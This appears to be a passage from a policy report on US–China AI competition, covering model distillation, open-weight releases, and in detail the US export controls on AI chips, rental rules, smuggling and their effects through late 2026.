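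The laboratories also learned from other people's work without permission. Grogan recalls that OpenAI told the British government that training modern AI without copyrighted material would be "impossible". Lichtenberg (2026) treats Anthropic's complaint as part of a long argument over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. In a 2025 case against Anthropic, a federal judge in California drew a useful line, holding that training Claude on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion.

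The same distinction applies to distillation, where the wrong lies in how a company gets another model's answers. Training on those answers is no different from what every laboratory does with other people's text. Getting them through thousands of fraudulent accounts is dishonest, and a laboratory that paid for its own use of pirated books is in no position to defend that or to be very indignant about it. "Theft" still seems too strong a word for most of it. The owner loses a competitive advantage but keeps the model, and the copier gets only some of the model's abilities, whereas a spy who takes the weights gets all of them.

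### Downloading a model lawfully

A state that wants a capable model without these legal problems can download an open-weight one. Licences vary, but the most permissive let anyone run, change and sell the model.

The state would get a model about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's general index, and four to seven months behind on AISI's cyber tasks. DeepSeek estimated that its own V4 model was three to six months behind, according to Lawfare.

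These figures agree quite well. However, Epoch AI's index combines many tests, so it can hide a much larger gap in one skill, and AISI's figure covers only cyber skills.

Both organisations also count from a closed model's release, but its developer may have been using it for months by then. A state is therefore further behind the laboratory itself than either figure indicates.

Copying may help to keep the gap short, but it also makes the gap hard to close, because a distiller can't start until the teacher is available and then has to collect answers, train and test. In the experiment with the larger student, the student overtook its teacher, and Chinese companies also do original research, so Bessent went too far when he concluded that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil. A gap of a few months is about what one would expect from either a skilled copier or a skilled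 independent developer with fewer chips.

### Whether to restrict open release

A developer that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers and repair faults. Publishing the weights gives all of that up permanently. Users can also train away a published model's refusals. Simon Lermen and two colleagues reported in 2023 that they had removed most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200.

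Anthropic argues that distillation makes this worse, because the copier gets a model's abilities without its safeguards and may then publish them. The loss of safeguards is plausible, since a student model trained on thousands of coding answers has few refusals to learn from. But the copier can add its own safeguards, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument. Just Security adds that once a Chinese laboratory publishes its weights, other Chinese laboratories and eventually the armed forces can build on them, and sanctions on individual companies can't easily stop that.

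The first argument for open-weight models is independence, since nobody abroad can switch off a government's own copy. Grogan relies on this argument, although he exaggerates when he says that open models already match closed ones on most tasks. Developers may also stop releasing new open models. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its strongest model of 2025.

Open weights also let outsiders test a model in private, as often as they like, and study its internal workings. A government worried about political censorship or hidden flaws can check more than it could through a foreign company's website. It still can't be sure of finding every problem, because nobody can read the training data from the weights or use them to find every hidden behaviour.

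Open-weight models are also a source of influence. WHDH reports that Chinese ones are becoming more popular because users can customise them and run them without a cloud provider, usually for less money. Developers who build products on Qwen or Kimi have a reason to stay with them, much as earlier developers stayed with Windows or Android. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes American complaints about distillation to unease about this. The unease seems real, and in its July 2025 AI plan the Trump administration told agencies to encourage American open models for much the same reason. Washington has banned Chinese models from some government purchases but hasn't banned them outright.

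Much of the disagreement depends on what else a criminal or a hostile state could download. Withholding a new open model protects almost nobody if it is no better at cyberattacks than last month's, and it gives up the influence that comes from releasing it. If the new model is far better, a delay gives defenders time to repair their systems. So the sensible rule would be to test models for dangerous skills before release and compare the results with those of models already available. But the strongest open models are mostly Chinese, so an American rule would mainly delay models that are, for now, seldom the most dangerous available.

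## How the export controls on AI chips work

A state needs chips whether it trains a frontier model, steals one or downloads one, and chips are easier to withhold than models or know-how. Anyone with a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing, but making an advanced chip takes one of the most complicated factories in the world. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on ASML's machines. Officials can also count chips because they have to be shipped, and a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of them.

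Export controls can slow the growth of a rival's stock of chips, but they can't take back the chips it already owns, which go on working for years.

### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

American export law applies to an H100 in a Malaysian data centre even though the chip may never have been in the United States. Nvidia designed it in California, but TSMC made it in Taiwan and another Asian company built it into a server.

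The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules and issues the licences. For goods made abroad, the bureau relies mainly on the foreign direct product rule. It requires an American licence for certain goods that are the direct product of particular American technology or software, or that come from a factory whose main equipment is such a product. The leading chip factories all use American machines, so the rule covers practically every advanced AI chip. A chip stays controlled after someone builds it into a foreign-made server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

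Companies that break the controls risk heavy penalties. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to the Chinese company Huawei in breach of a similar rule, even though it made many of them outside the United States. A foreign company with no American assets is harder to fine, but the bureau can put it on the Entity List and cut it off from American chips, machines and software.

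### How the rules measure a chip

The rules measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and its TPP is the same. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

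TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. Bandwidth matters most when running a model, because the chip has to keep reading the weights from memory as the model generates text.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 5,000 | About 2,000 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 3,350 |
| H20, made for China | 2,368 | 4,000 |
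| H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 8,000 |

### From the first controls to the Diffusion Rule

In October 2022 the bureau began requiring a licence to export chips to China if they had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia made versions with the data rate cut to 400 gigabytes per second and sold them in China. One of them, the H800, had the same TPP as the H100, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it.

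The bureau dropped the data-exchange test a year later. It added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop customers getting round the limit on speed by buying many small, fast chips. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the October 2023 rules also covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and shipments to many more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

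Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit just below the new limits. Its performance density is about 2.9 (2,368 ÷ 814), below the 3.2 at which a chip of that speed needed a licence. The H20 is slow at training, but it has more memory bandwidth than an H100, so it is quite good at running models.

Limits on chips would achieve little if China could make equally good ones. The October 2022 rules therefore also covered machines for making advanced chips, and stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories produce such chips. China could still buy machines from Japan and the Netherlands until those countries introduced similar limits in 2023. In October 2023 the United States added more machines to its list, apparently to match the Japanese and Dutch limits, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory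 that AI chips need, to the controls.

The two kinds of control support each other. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips have a reason to order Huawei's, and that money helps Huawei improve. But controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many chips Huawei can deliver. These controls work slowly, because a factory can keep using the machines it already has.

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which was far broader than the earlier controls. It required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, but let companies in the United States and 18 partner countries buy them freely. Licence applications for countries under American arms embargoes were likely to be refused. Most other countries could each receive up to 790 million TPP through the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes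 Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, or about 1,700 H100s, didn't need a licence.

The United States never enforced this rule. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, but it did not yet have a replacement.

### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. In July the government promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

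The H200 has about 6.7 times the H20's TPP. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would deny licences to export the H200 to China. The bureau now decides case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, but the newer B200 exceeds them.

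The exporter has to meet several conditions. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports of it to China can't exceed half the volume that has gone to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they are shipped. The exporter must also show that the buyer isn't military and that the buyer checks who uses the chips.

The volume cap is looser than it looks because it rises with American sales. If Nvidia sold a million H200s in the United States, it could apply to send 500,000 to China, three times as many as would be needed to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days.

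President Trump had said the government would take 25% of the sales. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 Act forbids fees for licence applications, so the government instead put a 25% tariff on these chips when they enter the United States. Chips that stay for uses such as American data centres are exempt. The tariff applies to chips made in Taiwan and sent to China because they have to pass through an American laboratory on the way. The bureau still expects to refuse applications to send the same chips to China directly from another country (Federal Register, 2026).

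### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could apparently rent them in another country. The bureau advised in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Data centres in South-East Asia grew quickly by renting out chips this way. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

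The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it is already in force while the public comments on it, until 19 January 2027. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, as the bureau announced.

The main change is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. Anyone who sends advanced AI chips or servers to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever it operates. The 12 million TPP threshold appears to apply to all these customers combined.

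An operator can't stay under the limit by dividing its chips between connected buildings. If separate sites share resources and workloads as a single system, the bureau treats them as "linked data centres" and adds up the computing they provide.

The seller can't avoid the rule by not asking questions. It must find out how the data centre checks its customers, and whether people or companies from the restricted countries own or control any of those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule covers indirect use too, such as a Singaporean company renting the chips to train a model for a Chinese customer. The bureau's explanation also covers a company that only supplies a Chinese customer with models, which could affect a great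 many ordinary software businesses unless the bureau narrows it.

The duty continues after delivery. An operator that rents to European customers and later switches to Chinese ones needs a licence once it passes the threshold, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Operators that were already above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos to show people, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. A Chinese shopping site can therefore keep using rented chips to rank its products, but it can't use the exemption to run a chatbot.

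Separately, sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, whoever will use them. The bureau considers chips unusually likely to be diverted there. With these additions, the requirement covers about 45 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

Companies with an American headquarters or parent don't need this licence in the five countries if the supplier sends the bureau monthly reports listing the buyers and chips. This gives Amazon or Microsoft an advantage over a local cloud company in Malaysia. But the new data-centre control has no exemption for American companies, so Microsoft would still need permission to rent a large number of its chips in Malaysia to Alibaba.

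The Emirates get better terms than Singapore. Most shipments to the Emirates need a licence, but the bureau expects to approve it, and shipments that involve only pre-approved companies don't need one. For the five added countries, the bureau decides case by case. The difference probably reflects the large AI deals between Washington and Abu Dhabi, and how much computing Chinese companies already rent in South-East Asia. Data centres in the Emirates are still subject to section 744.24 if they serve Chinese customers.

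For a Chinese company, the rules now work like this:

| What the company wants | How the bureau treats it |
|---|---|
| H200s sent from the United States to China | Case by case, if the exporter meets the January conditions |
| B200s in China | Presumes refusal |
| H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia | Presumes refusal |
| To rent more than 12 million TPP in Malaysia | Case by case |
| To rent less than that | No licence under section 744.24 |

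Alibaba has a better chance of importing H200s to Hangzhou than of installing its own in Malaysia, because the January policy made an exception for sales that passed through the United States and the bureau did not extend it to Chinese companies' sites outside China.

The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its country caps and its controls on model weights. It keeps one part, the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Without that reach, the bureau would find it much harder to control chips shipped from Taiwan to a friendly country.

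Chip factories already had to presume that certain advanced chips were meant for AI data centres, and the rule also removes some of the ways they could show otherwise. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to design an AI chip and have TSMC make it by describing it as something harmless. It may also disrupt honest designers, including some in Israel, who don't yet have the bureau's approval.

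### What 12 million TPP can do

At 15,800 TPP each, 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s. With newer chips the number is smaller, at about 330 B200s. Over 100 days, at the 35% utilisation assumed earlier, the 760 chips would do:

760 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 million ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is less than 0.5% of the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4. A customer just below the threshold would need about 60 years to complete a training run of that size.

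These chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, in less than five months. Distillation would be much quicker. A model of DeepSeek-V3's size would take about three days to train once through the 302 billion tokens that, by the rough estimate given earlier, Alibaba may have collected from Claude. At 10% of their top speed, the chips could also run the finished DeepSeek-V3 at about a million tokens a second, enough to give nearly nine million people 10,000 tokens a day each.

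WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, because the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders was more than twice as high. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the old allowance limited what one buyer could purchase in a year, whereas the new threshold limits how much computing a data centre can provide at any one time. The warning is still reasonable for data centres, which may exceed the threshold with only a few Chinese customers.

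A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres. To do a Grok 4-sized run in 100 days, it would need more than 200 such data centres, and it would have to make chips in different places work together, which is slow. If the data centres connected their systems to help, they would probably count as linked data centres. It is less clear whether they would if the customer's own software coordinated the chips.

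Splitting is much more useful for jobs that don't need all the chips at once. The company could serve users from one site, run small experiments at another and produce training text at a third. Developers use most of their research computing for work other than the final training run, and much of that work can be divided. Each data centre's operator would see only its own part, and nobody would have to add up the total unless officials asked.

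Even a small rental can involve chips that needed an export licence. The bureau says its 2023 rules already required a licence for chips sent abroad if a Chinese company was to use more than half of the data centre's computing. On that reading, a Chinese company that wanted 760 chips would need a data centre with at least 1,520 to avoid the requirement.

The new rule also applies only to data centres outside the United States. It doesn't appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia, because those chips have never left the country. American companies and officials can monitor such customers more closely, but monitoring is a different safeguard from requiring a licence.

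### Whether the bureau had the power

The 2018 Act gives the bureau authority over exports, re-exports and transfers, but renting a chip moves nothing across a border. To cover rentals, the bureau treats a forbidden change in how an operator uses its chips as a transfer within the country. That interpretation may be valid for an operator that agreed to conditions when it bought the chips, but it seems more doubtful for one that bought them years ago without any.

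WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over cloud access. That support is awkward for the bureau because it suggests the bureau thought it needed the law. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law.

The bureau's claim about 2023 is weaker still. The bureau now says that companies that broke the rule on majority use should report themselves. But in May 2025 it described training AI for Chinese companies on rented chips only as a "red flag" for possible military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Such a mild warning would have been strange if the training already required a licence. A data centre that relied on the earlier advice would have a good defence against punishment for past rentals.

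A successful challenge to the whole rule is less likely. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law normally used to challenge federal agencies, so a company would have to argue that the bureau had clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Companies also have a reason not to sue, because the same bureau decides their licence applications.

### Congress and chips that report their location

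Some members of Congress want tighter control over sales to China than the president does. The AI OVERWATCH Act would treat exports of advanced chips rather like arms sales, giving Congress 30 days to block a licence. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026 by 42 votes to two. But the president could veto a resolution blocking a sale, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. The bill would probably have more effect by forcing the government to disclose and defend each large sale.

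The Chip Security Act, which members of both chambers introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Neither bill appears to have become law by the end of November 2026. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

A trusted computer can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a message, so the chip doesn't need a satellite receiver. A computer in Singapore, for example, can send the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Sanya, on China's southern coast, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip isn't in China.

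A smuggler could delay a chip's response to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem nearer without stealing its key or using the key from another machine. A slow response could mean either that the chip has moved or that the network is poor. A chip with no outside connection can't respond at all. If a thousand chips in one Malaysian shipment stopped responding in the same week, an inspector would at least know which shipment to investigate.

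These checks could be fairly cheap. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software to estimate where its chips are. Making the checks compulsory might lose Nvidia some legal sales in China, since regulators there summoned the company in July 2025 over fears that its H20 chip could be tracked or switched off from abroad.

Location checks would help most against smuggling. They wouldn't detect the rentals that the November rule covers, because a check on a chip in Malaysia would give the same result whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Hangzhou. Officials would still need the data centre's customer records to find out who is using the chip.

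## What the chip controls have achieved

The chip controls have worked if China has less AI today than it would have had without them. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so people usually compare China with the United States. That comparison can mislead because Chinese models could trail American ones for reasons unrelated to chips, or stay close behind even though the controls have slowed China's progress a great deal.

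The answer also depends on what one measures. The controls might affect the quality of China's best models, the number of copies it can run and the growth of its own chip industry, but they may not push all three in the same direction. For example, a shortage of Nvidia chips could hurt Alibaba's customers this year but help Huawei for a decade.

### The gap between the best models

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. These figures run only to the end of 2025, but the gap seems to have changed little since. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 scored 150.

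Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes instead that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7% in March 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. These figures probably come from different tests, since the earlier one is a range and the later one is a single percentage. A small percentage gap can also represent several months of progress. On Epoch AI's index, 2.7% of a score of 160 is about four points, which the frontier takes nearly four months to gain.

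Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the debate. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), reviews the 35 test results that Moonshot published. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the tests, but Kimi K3 also came third on the Artificial Analysis index, which Moonshot doesn't control.

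After four years of controls, China's best models are about as close to the frontier as before, or closer. The controls may still have held them back. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixteenth of its speculative figure for GPT-5, and the model scored only five points lower than GPT-5. Moonshot would presumably have done better with more chips, but its success also suggests that good methods, and perhaps distillation, can make up for much of a shortage. The controls probably delayed China's best models by some months, but nobody has measured how many.

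### How many copies China can run

The effect on China's total computing power looks much larger. Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation that favours the controls. The paper assumes that Nvidia made 4.5 million AI chips in 2025. If China had kept its old share, it would have received about a million of them. Instead it had between 200,000 and 400,000 weaker chips from Huawei, plus whatever its companies could import lawfully, smuggle or rent abroad.

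China's share might have fallen anyway, because American companies have been buying so many chips. The Next Web puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. But the controls account for some of that difference, because Chinese companies can't spend money on chips that nobody may sell them. They spend heavily on lawful products they want. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

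Chinese developers say they are short of chips. CFR notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper in December 2025. A company might exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weak model, so prices are better evidence. CNA reports that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, including its share of the server, compared with about $26,000 for an H100 in 2025. Few buyers would pay so much if Huawei could supply an equally good chip. But Beijing was also restricting imports by then, so the price reflects both governments' policies.

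### How fast the chip industry grows

CFR compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's in a cautious scenario and in one that is deliberately generous to Huawei:

| Chips made per year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei, generous case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, generous case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

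In the median case, Huawei's share is below 3% and falls to 1% by 2027. Huawei doubles its output, but its share falls because Nvidia's chips improve faster. Nvidia's best chip had about five times the total processing performance of Huawei's at the end of 2025, and under the companies' published plans it would have 17 times as much by late 2027. The chips Huawei planned for 2026 were slower than its existing Ascend 910C. CFR attributes this to the controls on chipmaking machines, which have kept SMIC, China's leading chip factory, at a manufacturing standard that Nvidia last used in 2020.

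These forecasts are less certain than they look in the table. Even for 2025, the US Commerce Department expected 200,000 Chinese AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected up to 400,000. CFR also leaves out other Chinese designers and relies on product plans that either company could miss or beat. But the gap is so wide that fairly large errors wouldn't close it.

Some of Huawei's chips contain dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits) made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. TSMC made nearly three million dies in 2023 and 2024 that ended up with Huawei in breach of the controls. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another American research organisation, says that Huawei probably obtained them through a company called Sophgo, which has denied doing business with Huawei. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so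 three million would be enough for almost four years of production at 400,000 chips a year, if Huawei could find the high-bandwidth memory to go with them.

Huawei nevertheless expects its revenue from AI chips to grow 60% to $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, a polemical newsletter article. Critics of the controls point to this growth, while defenders point to the falling share of computing power. Both can be right, since a company can grow quickly and still lose share if its main competitor grows faster.

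### The H200 as a test

In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, creating something close to an experiment. If chips were what China lacked, imports should have surged once the controls were relaxed.

CNAS estimates that the cap in the January 2026 rule allowed sales equivalent to 890,000 H200s, more than twice the 390,000 it expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. The production figure is an average of two forecasts, one of 300,000 Huawei chips and one of 700,000. CNAS doesn't expect the cap to rise much, because American buyers have moved on to newer chips.

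*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses the same cap and calculates that full sales would raise China's processing power by more than 250% over its "projected 2026 baseline". If 890,000 chips are 250% of the baseline, the baseline is about 356,000. That is close to CNAS's estimate of a single year's Chinese production, so the baseline is probably what China would otherwise add in 2026, not everything it already owns. The increase would still be very large. CFR considered exports of three million H200s in 2026, far above the cap, and concluded that China couldn't produce that much computing power in a year until 2028 or 2029.

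By November 2026, Chinese companies had received a small fraction of this. The table shows how long different numbers of H200s would take to do a training run the size of Grok 4's, on the same assumptions as before.

| H200s or equivalent | What the number represents | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million | CFR's scenario for sales in 2026 | 6 days |
| 890,000 | The most the January rule allowed, according to CNAS and IAPS | 19 days |
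| 390,000 | China's own production in 2026, according to CNAS | 6 weeks |
| Under 200,000 | What Beijing was reportedly ready to approve in July | 12 weeks or more |
| 10,000 | What several large companies each received, according to CNA | 4½ years |

The main obstacle to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip was Beijing rather than Washington. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that by May Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but they held back after guidance from their own government. Chinese customs officers had been telling shipping agents since January that the H200 was not permitted. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries, about 10,000 chips each, in the summer. Regulators wanted most of the rest to stay in Hong Kong, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China,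 ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. But the 500,000 H200s that Nvidia then held for Chinese customers would have needed about 625 megawatts, more than all of Hong Kong's data centres can supply.

By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. On 17 November Colette Kress, speaking as Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips in the quarter to 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). At the H100's 2025 price, $2.4 billion would buy about 92,000 chips, roughly a tenth of what the rule allowed.

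Beijing had similarly told companies in August 2025 to stop buying the H20, which left Nvidia with about 700,000 chips it had promised to Chinese customers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. Chinese officials fear depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off. They also reportedly worry that chips passing through the United States could contain hidden flaws, and that imports would slow China's own chip development. In July 2026 they reportedly wanted companies to use H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference.

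Both sides of the debate over the controls find support in this result. In *Trump’s H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, a commentary republished by the Hudson Institute, Hsu reads Beijing's lack of enthusiasm as a sign that denying China particular chips no longer makes much difference. Defenders of the controls reply that Chinese companies plainly wanted the chips and that their government stopped them. CFR argued in December 2025 that China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, but that became harder to believe once 600,000 better chips had piled up in Hong Kong.

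The H200 episode most weakened the case that sales would keep China dependent on American chips. Some American officials had concluded that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips could slow China's drive for independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Beijing saw the same possibility and limited its purchases. It seems willing to accept fewer AI chips now in exchange for a stronger chip industry later. But Beijing made that choice after three years of American restrictions, so it doesn't show what China would have done without them.

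### Chips that got through

Some advanced chips reach Chinese users despite the controls, but estimates of smuggling vary widely. In a 2025 report for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. Smuggling would hardly matter at the low end of that range but would rival Huawei's whole output at the high end. Their median estimate was 140,000 chips, which would be nearly enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days, but only if a single owner had them all in one place.

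Prosecutions reveal only part of the chip smuggling. In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce departments counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, accused of smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Each billion dollars would buy about 38,000 H100s at the 2025 price, and fewer at smugglers' higher prices. The Bureau of Industry and Security probably misses a good deal of smuggling, since the hardware seized in a single case is typically worth more than its entire annual enforcement budget, according to City Journal.

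James Sanders of CNAS nevertheless told The Cipher Brief that the controls remain effective at current levels of smuggling. Smuggled chips cost far more, come without the maker's support, and are hard to obtain in the tens of thousands. By CNAS's figures, 140,000 chips a year would be less than a sixth of what the H200 rule alone allowed.

Renting chips abroad may have been a bigger leak, and it was generally lawful until November 2026. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule on rentals might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nobody knows how much of that equipment would have served Chinese customers. If it was a quarter of the lower figure, or $11 billion, it would buy about 300,000 GB200 chips at about $36,000 each. Those chips would have the computing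 power of about 760,000 H100s, nearly twice what CNAS estimated Chinese factories would make in 2026. The actual number would be somewhat lower, because Nvidia's data-centre revenue also includes networking equipment.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The article also describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open models, suggesting that the developers had trained them on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed sales of those chips to China. The patterns don't show whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented abroad, because a Blackwell chip would presumably leave the same traces wherever it was used.

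The most prominent alleged case involves both chip rental and chip diversion. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, rented out Nvidia chips in South-East Asia to customers including Alibaba. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 for suspected chip diversion. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, the month American and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises. But The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed went on receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission.

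Trade records show that a related Malaysian company bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026, as Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* reports. This total doesn't measure smuggling, because equipment that stayed in Malaysia and served Alibaba over a network was probably within the rules as companies then understood them. An October 2025 investigation alleged that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion of chips into China, which would be illegal.

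By late November the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation but had announced no charges against Megaspeed. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, five affiliates and Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that Apex was or could become involved in smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says inspections by American and Malaysian officials found no violations. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

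### Whether the controls speed up Chinese independence

The best argument against the controls is that they pushed Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. These companies used to prefer Nvidia's chips, which were faster and came with software that engineers already knew, and Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market. Chinese chipmakers therefore had few large buyers to pay for better designs or report faults, and few programmers writing software for their products. By removing Nvidia, the controls gave them both. Tech Policy Press argues that the restrictions convinced Chinese companies and officials that self-sufficiency was "no longer optional", and reports that Huawei executives acknowledge the part American policy played.

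Huawei has already recovered from one set of restrictions. Washington cut off its access to American technology in 2019, but in 2023 Huawei released a smartphone with an advanced processor that SMIC had made in China. Brookings presents this as evidence that cutting off a determined company can make it stronger. But a frontier training run needs many thousands of processors, each larger than the one in a phone, and Huawei's continuing trouble with AI chips suggests that making large processors in those quantities is much harder.

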